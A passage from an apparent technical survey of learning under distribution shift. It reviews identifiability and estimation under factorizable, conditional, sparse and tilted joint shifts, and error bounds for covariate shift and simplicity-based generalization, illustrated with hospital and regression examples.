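In the two-value hospital example, the free number is c = b(1)/b(0), which multiplies every patient's odds of illness. The covariate-shift answer has c = 1 and the label-shift answer has c = 4, but c = 16 fits the scans equally well and implies that 91% of patients are ill. Over all positive values of c, the error of the rule "predict Y = X" ranges from about 0.118 to just under 0.76. This is narrower than the unrestricted range of 0 to 1, but still too wide to be much use.

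In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche (2022) pointed out this lack of identifiability and urged caution about the estimation method in the original proposal. Without target labels, that method tended to return a covariate shift solution, so the original proposal grouped the inputs into discrete cells to prevent this.

With two classes, the target probability of illness is an increasing function of the source probability, so the source model still ranks patients correctly and only the cut-off is unknown. The target class proportions are enough to find it. Tasche proved that exactly one factorizable shift then fits, provided that the input is informative about the label but never determines it. If public health statistics showed that 70% of the target patients were ill, c would be about 1.5, and the chance of illness would be 87% with a shadow and 16% without one.

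The same theorem shows that factorizable joint shift cannot describe the effect of a new guideline that changes which patients receive a diagnosis but not how many, while the scans stay the same. The only factorizable shift that fits these conditions leaves the joint distribution of scans and diagnoses unchanged.

For more than two classes, Tasche gives an algorithm that alternates between matching the target's input distribution and matching its label distribution, but does not prove that it converges. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and every combination occurs in the source, the problem is the classical one of rescaling the rows and columns of a table to given totals, which has exactly one solution.

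### One common factor for every class

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that the input distribution changes by the same factor in every class:

P_T(x|k) = h(x) P_S(x|k) for every class k

They call this general conditional shift and give the example of a disease whose symptoms changed after the COVID-19 pandemic. Label shift is the case h = 1. If π_k is the target share of class k, Bayes' rule gives

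P_T(k|x) = π_k P_S(x|k) h(x) / Σ_j π_j P_S(x|j) h(x)

The factor h(x) cancels because it appears in every term, leaving the usual correction for label shift. The analyst therefore needs the class proportions but does not have to estimate h.

This looks almost as general as factorizable joint shift, but h(x)P_S(x|k) has to be a probability distribution for every k. The average of h over the source cases in each class must therefore equal 1, which imposes one equation per class. In the two-value example, the equations are

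0.9 h(1) + 0.1 h(0) = 1 and 0.2 h(1) + 0.8 h(0) = 1

and their only solution is h(1) = h(0) = 1, which is plain label shift. An input with M possible values leaves M − K numbers free if the K classes are linearly independent, so the assumption allows more when the inputs are more detailed.

Suppose radiologists grade scans as clear, faint or dark. The proportions are 10%, 30% and 60% among the ill and 60%, 30% and 10% among the healthy. The assumption allows faint scans to double to 60% in both groups if the proportions of the other two grades are both multiplied by 4/7. It doesn't allow a change in dark scans alone.

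This restriction also excludes most covariate shifts. Under covariate shift, P_T(x|k)/P_S(x|k) equals the input density ratio times P_S(Y=k)/P_T(Y=k). This ratio is the same for every class only if the class proportions have not changed. The restriction also excludes the earlier scanner example, in which the new scanner made shadows 1.06 times as frequent among the ill and 1.25 times as frequent among the healthy.

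Lang and Liu proved that the target is identifiable if the classes are linearly independent and each has a positive share. The reason is easiest to see through maximum likelihood:

1. For candidate proportions π, let M_π(x) be the mixture of the source classes in those proportions. The target inputs then require h(x) = P_T(x)/M_π(x).
2. The condition that h averages 1 within each class becomes Σ_x P_T(x) P_S(x|k)/M_π(x) = 1 for every k.
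3. These are exactly the equations for the maximum of the average of log M_π(X) over target inputs, which is the quantity that the EM algorithm maximises under label shift.
4. As under label shift, linear independence leaves this concave function with a single maximum, so only one π satisfies the equations.

The estimator of the class proportions is therefore the same as under label shift. Lang and Liu extend the guarantee for maximum likelihood to a wider set of shifts, but the guarantee does not hold for confusion-matrix inversion. Suppose 80% of target patients are ill and faint scans have doubled as above. Maximum likelihood recovers 80%. In the source, a classifier that calls every faint or dark scan ill had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.4. Inverting those rates gives 97%.

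Identification fails if the classes do not differ among the inputs that occur in the target. For instance, if h were zero for clear and dark scans, every target scan would be faint, and faint scans are equally common in both groups. Identification also fails when there are more classes than the input can distinguish. Tasche gives an example with a numerical outcome and a yes-or-no input, where the frequency of "yes" rises from about 16% to 40%. The EM algorithm, run from three starting points, matched the 40% almost perfectly each time but returned three clearly different outcome distributions.

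A good fit is also weak evidence for the assumption. Whenever the maximum likelihood proportions are all positive, dividing the target density by the fitted mixture gives a valid h, so the model fits the target inputs exactly. A covariate shift that had changed the class proportions could therefore go undetected and lead to the wrong correction. As Tasche notes, an exact fit is not always possible. If 95% of the scans in the two-value example showed a shadow, the maximum likelihood estimate would be that every patient is ill, and no valid h would exist.

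Lang and Liu estimate the source probabilities with a neural network and prove that the excess risk falls at the minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor. This rate depends on the structure of the source probabilities. If the log-odds are a smooth function of a sum of smooth functions of single inputs, the source sample of n cases contributes a term of about n^(−1/3) for smoothness 1, regardless of the number of inputs. Without such structure, the usual rate for ten inputs is n^(−1/12). The target sample of m cases contributes a term of m^(−1/2).

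### Letting only a few inputs shift

Another restriction limits how many inputs can shift with the label. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) introduced sparse joint shift, which lets the joint distribution of the label and at most m of the d inputs change in any way. The distribution of the remaining inputs must stay the same given the label and the shifted inputs, so the density ratio depends only on the label and the shifted inputs. When m = 0, this is label shift.

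The analyst need not know which inputs have shifted. Consider three inputs (age group, shadow and fever), of which at most one has shifted. Suppose that weights u(age, y) and v(shadow, y) both reproduce the target inputs. Subtracting one from the other gives, for every combination of inputs,

Σ_y [u(age, y) − v(shadow, y)] P_S(age, shadow, fever, y) = 0

Among patients with the same age group and scan result, each class's bracket is a fixed number and only fever varies. If fever is more common among the ill than the healthy in that group, the two classes are linearly independent there, so both brackets must be zero and the two explanations describe the same target. Chen and colleagues' general condition is that the classes remain linearly independent after fixing the truly shifted inputs and any other candidate set of up to m inputs.

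This is why the shift has to be sparse. If the two sets together include every input, no input is left to vary. Chen and colleagues warn of this when m exceeds d/2, but it can also happen when m equals d/2. With age group and shadow as the only inputs and m = 1, each scan result gives two equations, one per age group, for two unknown weights. A change tied to age can then usually be explained equally well as a change tied to the scan, as long as the weights are positive. If an analyst knew that age was the shifted input, the scan would only have to be informative within each age group.

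*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) proves that a shift which is sparse for one set of inputs is also sparse for every larger set. If all the inputs may shift, every target that the source covers meets the definition. A better fit from allowing more inputs to shift is therefore no evidence that those inputs have changed. Tasche also extends the definition to functions of the inputs, such as the length of a vector of measurements, and points out inconsistencies in Chen and colleagues' algorithms that could make the best solution harder to find.

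When inputs take finitely many values, Chen and colleagues' method tries each possible set of shifted inputs. For each set, it matches the frequencies of the classifier's predictions, using a form of confusion-matrix inversion for each combination of shifted values. With enough data, it finds the right set with high probability, and the error in the weights falls as one over the square root of the sample size. The error bound depends on the number of inputs only through its logarithm.

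In a test on COVID-19 data, the researchers raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones, a shift that satisfied the method's assumption by construction. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. The method estimated a change of 16.7 points without target labels, while confusion-matrix inversion estimated 26.3 points and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6.

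Shifts between US states and between years are a harder test. Across three datasets, the version for continuous inputs estimated the change in accuracy with a typical error of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for confusion-matrix inversion and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method. The version for discrete inputs did slightly worse than confusion-matrix inversion on one dataset. In simulations, the error often grew as more inputs shifted together with the label.

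### Exponential tilting

A third approach lets every input shift but restricts the formula for the density ratio. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, assume that, for each class k,

log [P_T(x, k) / P_S(x, k)] = α_k + θ_kᵀT(x)

where T(x) is a list of chosen features, such as the outputs of a pretrained network. If every θ_k is zero, this is label shift. If all classes share the same α and θ, it is covariate shift. In general it adds a linear function of T(x) to the log-odds, the same kind of adjustment that an analyst can fit under posterior shift using a few target labels. Here the only data available for fitting it are unlabelled target inputs. The method searches for the α_k and θ_k that make the reweighted source inputs match them.

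Several solutions may match the target data equally well. Suppose a test score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. In the target, the scores form two equally large groups around 1 and 3. Everyone's score could have risen by 1. Because a tilt can move a normal distribution to any other mean, the healthy could also have moved from 0 to 3 and the ill from 2 to 1. Both explanations give the same target scores but opposite predictions. Maity and colleagues compare this to label switching in clustering, where an algorithm can find the groups but can't tell which label belongs to which group.

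This cannot happen if every class has an anchor set, a set of inputs where no other class occurs in the source. On the anchor set of class k, the log density ratio of the inputs is α_k + θ_kᵀT(x), so enough different values of T(x) determine α_k and θ_k. The two normal distributions above have no anchor sets. Maity and colleagues call the condition mild on the basis of a synthetic experiment, but it requires each class to have some inputs for which the source label is certain.

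*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) avoids anchor sets by combining tilting with knowledge of which input features shift. It splits the inputs into group features x₁, such as age, and other features x₂, such as symptoms. It assumes that the tilt depends only on x₁ and that the distribution of x₂ given the label and group stays the same. These assumptions allow, for example, a change in how often cows appear on grass and camels on sand, which can mislead a classifier that relies on the background.

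Let A and B be the weights on healthy and ill patients within one group, and let p(x) be the source probability of illness. The density ratio of the inputs is then

P_T(x)/P_S(x) = A[1 − p(x)] + B p(x)

Two patients from the same group with different values of p(x) give two equations for A and B. Suppose older patients have a 9/11 chance of illness if their scan shows a shadow and a 1/9 chance if it doesn't, and the ratios for these scans are 1.38 and 0.53. Solving the equations gives A = 0.4 and B = 1.6.

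With d group features, it is enough to do this for d + 1 groups whose features do not all lie on one plane of dimension lower than d, because the tilt formula then determines the weights for all other groups. Identification fails if symptoms add nothing to the group features in predicting illness, which labelled source data can reveal. Without target labels, it is harder to check whether symptoms still have the same distribution within each group.

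### Prediction sets under tilting

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration cases to build sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, weights the calibration cases by an estimated tilt. The sets keep their chosen coverage if the weights are correct, and otherwise fall short by at most the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one the estimated weights imply.

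In Choi's theory, identification fails if X and Y are independent in the source. A tilt that depends only on Y then leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so no number of target inputs can reveal it. Identification can also fail when the inputs do help predict the outcome. In one of Choi's models, the outcome is positive or negative and an input V between −1 and 1 predicts its sign. Two tilts give the same distribution of target inputs, but at V = 0.5 one implies an 87% chance of a positive outcome and the other 13%. Excluding interactions between V and the outcome removes the second tilt, but the inputs cannot show whether that exclusion is right.

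Choi then kept to a family in which the target was identifiable and weakened the link between V and the outcome's sign. With the true weights, coverage was close to the nominal 90% at every strength of the link.

| Strength of the link | Distance between true and estimated target | Coverage, weights only | Coverage, weights and adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 90.4% | 89.9% |
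| 0.5 | 0.11 | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 81.9% | 73.0% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 72.7% | 49.3% |

The last column also applies the estimated tilt to the model's predictions. At full strength this shortened the prediction sets by 30% with little loss of coverage, but it made the results worse when the estimated tilt was badly wrong. With no link, half of the 30 runs estimated a shift in the wrong direction.

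At a strength of 0.25 the target is still identifiable, so the loss there came from estimation. A two-step method first corrected the other input, then estimated the share of positive outcomes by confusion-matrix inversion. Using weights only, it kept coverage at 90.4%. On real gas-sensor data, where nobody knows whether the tilt formula holds, adjusting the predictions reduced coverage from 91.1% to 74.0% in one batch. Choi leaves open how to decide on that adjustment without target labels.

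### Hidden subgroups

Sometimes the shift is simple but involves an unrecorded variable. For example, patients may belong to subgroups that differ in their scans, their illnesses and the relation between the two. If only the subgroup proportions change, neither covariate shift nor label shift necessarily holds. If the subgroup were recorded in the source data, this would be label shift with the subgroup in place of the label.

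*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of extra source data in place of the unobserved subgroup variable. Proxies are variables related to the subgroup, as a postcode is to income. Concepts are intermediate variables between input and label, such as the findings a radiologist notes before a diagnosis. Together with unlabelled target data, these identify the best target predictor without a parametric model.

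*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) identifies that predictor without recovering the subgroups. It estimates a "bridge function", which uses the proxies to account for the hidden variable's effect. The method requires proxies and either concepts or data from several sources. It avoids the strict assumptions usually needed to identify a hidden variable's distribution, but a proxy unrelated to the subgroup would not help.

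### The restrictions compared

All the rows below require labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and a source that covers the target.

| Restriction | Further data or knowledge needed | What breaks identification |
|---|---|---|
| Factorizable joint shift | Target class proportions (sufficient for two classes) | Without the proportions, every positive b fits |
| General conditional shift | None | Classes that are linearly dependent among the inputs occurring in the target |
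| Sparse joint shift | A limit on how many inputs shift | Half or more of the inputs may shift, or the rest do not separate the classes |
| Exponential tilting | Features T(x) that make the formula true | Inputs independent of labels, or label switching when there are no anchor sets |
| Group-label tilting | Which inputs are group features | Other inputs add no information about the label within groups |
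| Hidden subgroup shift | Proxies, plus concepts or several sources | Proxies unrelated to the subgroup |

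## When several models fit the training data equally well

Several models may fit the source labels equally well but disagree on the target. An analyst may then be unable to learn a good model from those labels, even under covariate shift and with the target distribution of inputs known. Ge and colleagues rule out this problem by assumption, so their 2023 theorem describes what source data can achieve when only one model fits best.

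### How much a covariate shift costs

The models in the theorem have d parameters, collected in a vector β, and give each label a probability (or density) for each input. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability. Since the class is well-specified, some value β* gives the true relation. The Fisher information matrices of the source and the target are

I_S = E_S[∇²ℓ(X, Y, β*)] and I_T = E_T[∇²ℓ(X, Y, β*)]

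where E_S and E_T are averages over the two distributions and ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. If I_S is large in some direction, a small error in that direction clearly worsens the fit to the source, so the data determine that direction precisely. If I_T is large there, the same error is costly on the target.

Once the number of source cases n is large enough, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

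excess risk ≤ c Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No method can do much better. For any method, every small region of parameter values contains one where the expected excess risk is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). The two bounds match up to a constant and the logarithm, and they describe the particular source and target at hand, not the worst possible pair.

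In linear regression with noise of variance 1, both matrices contain the average products of pairs of inputs. Suppose the source has ten independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Without a shift, both matrices are the identity and the trace is 10. If the mean of one input is 10 in the target, the average square of that input becomes 101 and the trace rises to 110. The excess risk is roughly half the trace divided by n, so with 1,000 cases it rises from 0.005 to 0.055. That input's coefficient is estimated as precisely as before, but in the target its error is multiplied by values around 10.

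Maximum likelihood needs no correction for the shift because β* gives the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore under any mix of inputs. Weighting the cases by the density ratio also leads to β*, but it adds noise. If the target mean moves by only 2 in the regression example, the trace is 14 for maximum likelihood, while the corresponding quantity for the weighted estimate is about 677. Weighting therefore needs about 48 times as many cases for the same precision.

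The result applies to models with a fixed number of parameters. Ge and colleagues note that other researchers had proved maximum likelihood suboptimal under covariate shift for certain kernel models, which don't have a fixed number of parameters.

### Where the proof needs a unique fit

Besides covariate shift and a well-specified class, the upper bound rests on three assumptions:

- The gradient and curvature of the average loss at β*, computed from the sample, are close to their expected values.
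- The third derivatives of the loss are bounded, so the curvature changes gradually.
- The average loss on the sample has only one local minimum.

For the lower bound, both Fisher matrices must be invertible and change smoothly with the parameter, and the excess risk must be convex. The proof of the upper bound uses the inverse of I_S and the single minimum at different points:

1. Let g be the gradient of the sample loss at β*. Its expected value is zero, and its covariance is I_S/n.
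2. Near β*, moving the parameter by Δ changes the sample loss by about gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀI_SΔ. The lowest point is at Δ = −I_S⁻¹g, which exists for every g only if I_S has an inverse.
3. The sample loss therefore has a local minimum close to β*. Since it has no other minimum, this one must be the maximum likelihood estimate. Otherwise the estimate could be a distant parameter that fits equally well.
4. The error Δ has covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. On the target it costs about ½ΔᵀI_TΔ, which averages Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n).

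The sample size at which the bound begins to hold also depends on the shift. In the regression example, it is of order 10 without a shift and of order 1,000 when the mean moves by 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. For logistic regression, the proof gives d⁴(1 + r⁶), where r is the size of the shift, though Ge and colleagues say this figure may be too high.

### When the model class is wrong

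If no model in the class gives the true relation, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose Y equals X² plus noise and the analyst fits a line through the origin. In the source, X is 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest, and in the target these shares are reversed. The best slope is 1.5 on the source and about 1.94 on the target. Unweighted maximum likelihood on source data converges to 1.5, which leaves an excess risk of about 0.33 on the target however large the sample. Giving weight ¼ to source cases with X = 1 and weight 4 to those with X = 2 makes the slope converge to about 1.94.

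Ge and colleagues proved that the excess risk of weighted maximum likelihood also falls as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the density ratio is bounded. In the bound, Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) replaces Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹). H_w is the average curvature on the target. G_w is the source average of the squared weight times the outer product of the gradient with itself, so large weights increase the bound. They constructed a problem in which no method achieves a better rate. This optimality result is weaker than the one for well-specified models, which covers a broad class of problems.

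Weights may help little in practice, even in their example of why weights are necessary. Again Y is X² plus noise and the model is a line through the origin, but X is normal with variance 1 and mean −10 in the source and +10 in the target. The best slope is about −10.2 on the source and +10.2 on the target. In theory, the weighted estimate converges to the target slope. But noise aside, it stays negative until the sample contains a positive input, and each source case has only about an 8 in 10²⁴ chance of having one. The guarantee for weighted likelihood does not apply because the density ratio, e^(20x), is unbounded.

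### Why the best fit may not be unique

Phase retrieval, described earlier, is the harmless case, because β and −β make the same predictions everywhere. Ge and colleagues recovered the usual type of bound by working with the matrix ββᵀ, which is the same for both signs. The loss is quadratic in this matrix, so the data determine it, and the estimate must be close to β* or −β*. The proof requires a much larger sample, of order d⁸(1 + r⁸).

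The problem is more serious when the source never varies an input that matters in the target. Suppose a hospital predicts recovery time from age, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and from whether the patient took a new drug. If no source patient took it, the drug input is always zero and I_S is singular:

I_S = [1 0; 0 0]

If no source patient takes a drug, every coefficient for it fits the source data equally well. If half the target patients take the drug and its true effect is b, a model with coefficient a has an excess risk of at least (a − b)²/4. Another million source patients who don't take the drug would not change this bound. If no target patient takes the drug, the wrong coefficient adds no risk. The excess risk comes from directions in which the source data carry no information but the target data do.

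A drug that few source patients take causes a milder version of the problem. If a share q of source patients takes it, the drug contributes 0.5/q to the trace, which is 50 when q is 1% and 500 when q is 0.1%. The added error from the shift therefore grows without limit as q approaches zero, although the coefficient remains identifiable until q reaches zero.

In overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training cases, many different parameter values can fit the sample equally well, even if I_S is invertible. Take a linear model with two coefficients and one training case with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 5. The coefficients (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit exactly, but for a patient with inputs (0, 1) they predict 1, 0 and 5. Gradient descent started at zero ends at (2, 1), because every step is a multiple of the inputs. A method that favours few nonzero coefficients could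 give (2.5, 0). If there is no noise, a second case with inputs in a different ratio would determine both coefficients. By contrast, a drug's effect cannot be learned from untreated patients alone, however many there are.

### Choosing the simplest fit

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, replace the unique fit with another assumption: of all the parameters that fit the source equally well, the true one is the simplest. A function R(β) measures complexity, for example the sum of squared parameters. The estimator minimises

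average source loss + λR(β)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their first theorem covers isolated fits. For example, suppose the label is sin(βx) plus noise, the source inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2 and 3, and β lies between −2π and 2π. If the true value is β* = 1, then β = 1 − 2π ≈ −5.28 fits just as well, but at x = ½ the first predicts 0.48 and the second −0.48. With complexity R(β) = β², the first has complexity 1 and the second about 27.9.

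Let Δ be the gap in complexity between β* and the next simplest fit. The penalty must favour β* by more than the sampling error in the loss could favour a rival, so λ is set to 8B₀√(log n/n)/Δ, where B₀ measures that sampling error. But the penalty also pulls the estimate away from β* by an amount proportional to λ. The resulting bound is

excess risk ≤ c [Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) + B₀²‖I_T^(1/2) I_S⁻¹ ∇R(β*)‖²/Δ²] × log n / n

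The first term is the error due to covariate shift, as before. The second is the error from choosing among the fits, and it quadruples when the gap is halved. The rate is still 1/n up to a logarithmic factor. However, the theorem requires an invertible information matrix at every fit, so it doesn't cover the case of the drug that nobody took.

The second theorem is meant for a continuous set of fits, some of them almost as simple as β*. It replaces the inverse of I_S with the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions where the source has information. It also assumes that, for some τ of at least 9, any fit that is only slightly more complex than β* satisfies

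distance from β* ≤ (extra complexity)^τ

The rate is then n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), which is about n^(−0.93) at τ = 9 and approaches 1/n as τ grows.

The theorem also assumes that R is smooth, so this condition cannot hold on a continuous set of fits. As stated, the theorem therefore adds nothing for the continuous sets it was designed for. Close to β*, a smooth R changes by at most a constant C times the distance ε, so the condition would require ε ≤ (Cε)⁹, which is false for every small enough ε. With squared parameters and an unused coefficient whose true value is zero, the extra complexity is ε², so τ would have to be ½.

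In the drug example, the drug's coefficient does not affect the source loss, so any positive penalty on its square sets it to exactly zero. If the drug has no effect on recovery, the model predicts as well on the target as one that never included the drug. If the drug shortens recovery by three days, the model has a permanent excess risk of 2.25 when half the target patients take it.

Neither theorem covers phase retrieval, because β and −β are equally simple. Ge, Wang and colleagues suggest treating parameters as equivalent if they have the same predictions and complexity, but leave the proof to future work.

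### Experiments on new combinations

The idea came from an experiment with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The images showed circles that were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background. The researchers trained the model on four of the eight combinations, with 50,000 images of each. It then produced accurate images of the remaining four, although many other functions would have fitted the training images equally well.

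They studied a simpler version with a small neural network trained to return its input, a point in three-dimensional space. The training points lay near four corners of a cube. The network also gave roughly correct outputs near the other four, where its mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.016, compared with 0.0006 in training. They then trained other networks to be right at the original corners and wrong at the new ones. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the first.

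The experiments make the assumption plausible for tasks of this kind, where each attribute contributes separately to the output. They don't test the penalised estimator, since the paper describes ordinary training with no penalty on the weights. They also compare the correct network only with alternatives that the researchers designed to be wrong in particular ways, so a simpler wrong network may still exist.

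### When fitting the noise does little harm

An overparameterised linear model can fit every training label, noise included, and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined when this still happens under covariate shift in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*. They assume that the source inputs vary a lot in k major directions and only slightly in a very large number of minor ones. The model uses the minor directions to fit the noise. A new source input is almost at right angles to the directions used to fit the noise, so the noise barely affects its prediction.

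They analysed ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and includes the smallest exact fit as its limiting case. Up to a constant, and relative to the variance of the noise in the labels, the noise adds to the target error

Tr(T)/n + (n/R_k) × m

- T compares the target with the source in the major directions, so the first term is the counterpart of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n.
- R_k is the effective number of minor directions.
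- m compares the size of the target's variation in the minor directions with the source's.

Suppose n = 100, k = 10 and there are 10,000 equally small minor directions. Without a shift, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01. If the target varies 25 times as much in every minor direction, the second term rises to 0.25. In simulations with shifts of up to 100 times, the error still fell at about 1/n, though from a higher level. The distribution of the target's variation among the minor directions hardly matters, as long as the total is small.

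Ridge regression does much worse if directions that were minor in the source become major in the target. Tang and colleagues give an example in which k directions have variance 1 in the source and about √n have variance 1/√n, but all of them have variance 1 in the target. Only the major source directions affect the outcome. A weak penalty leaves too much noise in the minor coefficients, while a strong one also shrinks the major coefficients. They prove that no choice of penalty makes the excess risk fall faster than 1/√n.

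Principal component regression avoids this compromise. It finds the k directions in which the source inputs vary most, then fits an ordinary regression on those alone. In the same example, its error falls as 1/n. The table gives approximate excess squared errors for k = 10, with a noise variance of 1 and squared true coefficients that sum to 1.

| Source cases | Ordinary least squares | Ridge regression, λ = n^0.75 | Principal components, major directions known |
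|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.0019 | 0.00001 |

Least squares doesn't improve with more data because the trace grows as fast as the sample size. With 10,000 cases there are 100 minor directions, each with a hundredth as much variance in the training data as in the target, and together they contribute 10,000 to the trace. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, which also had to estimate the major directions, the errors fell as n^(−0.99) for principal components and n^(−0.48) for ridge regression with the best penalty.

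The improvement again depends on an assumption about the true coefficients. Principal component regression leaves out minor directions, so if one of them has a true coefficient of 0.3, the omission causes an error of 0.09 that more data does not reduce. This is five times the ridge error at 10,000 cases.

### Averaging over the fits

A Bayesian analyst can average the predictions of all the fits, weighted by their posterior probability, instead of choosing one. In the drug example, the source contains no information about the drug, so if the prior treats its effect as independent of the other coefficients, the effect's posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The predictive variance for a treated patient is 10, of which 1 comes from ordinary noise and 9 from uncertainty about the drug's effect.

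The next table compares this with a model that sets the effect to zero. The comparison assumes that everything else is known exactly from the source, and measures excess risk by the negative log-likelihood for treated patients.

| True effect of the drug | Excess risk, effect set to zero | Excess risk, averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 18 | 2.50 |

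Averaging scores worse than the simplest model if that model is right and better if it is wrong. Neither column changes with the size of the source sample. Averaging predicts the same recovery time as the model without a drug effect, so the two are equally bad by squared error, and averaging does better only because its prediction is more uncertain.

### Slow learning near a singular point

A parameter can be identifiable everywhere except at one point and still be very hard to estimate near that point. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) derives the best possible error for a class of such problems. In the simplest example, each observation consists of two independent normal variables with variance 1. The first has mean v and the second has mean λv², where v lies between −1 and 1 and λ between 1 and 2. The goal is to estimate the product vλ. When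 v = 0, λ has no effect on the data, but the product is zero whatever the value of λ.

The product is hard to estimate when v is small but not zero. The pairs (v, λ) = (t, 1) and (t, 2) differ by t in the product, but by only t² in the mean of the second variable, so n observations give evidence of order nt⁴ for one over the other. When t is about n^(−1/4), no method can reliably tell them apart, and a squared error of order n^(−1/2) is unavoidable for some values in this range. At a fixed v, the error eventually falls as 1/n, but for v = 0.1 this requires far more than 10,000 observations.

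More generally, if the likelihood first depends on the hidden parameter at order k in v, the worst-case squared error falls as n^(−1/k). Yang and Wu also found the exact constant in this rate and an estimator that attains it. One of their applications is logistic regression on an input recorded with error, where the variances of the input and the error are both unknown. There k is 5, so halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. In a model of random networks k is 6, and halving the error takes 64 times as much.

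These results involve no shift between source and target, and a shift could make the problem worse. Suppose v is 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target, with the same λ in both. With 10,000 observations and v known, the standard error of λ is 1, as large as the whole range of λ. This uncertainty changes the product λv by at most 0.1 in the source, but by up to 1 in the target.

### Is the simplest fit the true one?

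Source data cannot test the simplicity assumption directly, because all the competing models fit the data equally well. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs. If the top-left pixel is red in every training image, the classifier may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may have learned to do that and then reverse its answer whenever that pixel is yellow. Both rules give the same answers on the training images.

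They relate this to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". "Green" seems simpler, but for people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need the longer definition.

One approach is to prefer rules that use few of a given list of input features. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of N features, and the learner considers only such rules. Let v be the VC dimension of the rules on any k features. Up to logarithmic factors, (v + k log N)/ε training cases are enough for every rule consistent with them to have an error of at most ε on the target, provided that the features used by that rule and the true rule have the same joint distribution there as in the source. Everything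 else about the inputs may change. The total number of features matters little, since increasing N from a thousand to a million only doubles the term k log N.

In the photograph example, "cat or dog" can count as one feature and the pixel's colour as another. Setting k = 1 excludes the reversing rule. Setting k = 2 allows it, and the guarantee then covers that rule only on targets where the pixel stays red. The protection therefore depends on knowing how many features the true rule needs.

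Even a correct limit on complexity may not single out the true rule. Suppose a hospital scans all its ill patients, and only those, on a machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. A rule based on the mark needs one pixel, while one based on signs of the disease may need thousands. The simplest rule that fits the data is therefore the one based on the mark, which is wrong at any hospital with a different machine. Similarly, temperature readings taken only at noon fit a constant temperature, which is simpler than the actual daily cycle.

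Earlier work on neural networks found this problem in practice. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that networks can ignore complex features in favour of simple ones that predict the training labels equally well, and argues that accidental patterns are more likely to be the simpler ones when the task is complex. Training a varied set of models produced some that did better out of distribution. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* proposes that the misleading features in many datasets are simple but still predict the label, and reports supporting experiments. Preferring the simpler solution worked for the coloured circles because the true rule treated each attribute separately, but it is a poor guide when the data contain an easy shortcut.

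The measure of simplicity can also depend on arbitrary choices. In the earlier case, two measurements always coincide in the source and their true combined effect is 1. Minimising the sum of squared coefficients gives each a coefficient of ½. If a laboratory reports the second measurement in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times as large, and the same criterion assigns 99% of the effect to it. In a target where only the first measurement rises by one unit, the prediction now changes by 0.01 instead of 0.5. Standardising the inputs removes the effect of units, but is also a choice about what counts as simple.

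A related difficulty is that rotating the axes of the input space can turn a rule that uses few features into one that uses many. Aaronson and colleagues address this by letting the rule depend on a few directions of any orientation. This gives the same kind of guarantee if source and target match along those directions, but the required sample size can grow in proportion to N instead of log N.

Target labels test the assumption more directly. In the drug example, if the effect of age is already known, we could estimate the drug's effect from the outcomes of 100 treated patients with a standard error of 0.1, regardless of the effect's true size or which model was simplest.

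### Why these repairs do not solve posterior shift

The penalty, principal components and Bayesian averaging are all ways to recover the source relation. That is the right goal under covariate shift, because β* also holds in the target. Under posterior shift, the target has its own parameter, β_T, which may not fit the source at all, so even finding β* exactly leaves the permanent error described earlier for changed regression coefficients.

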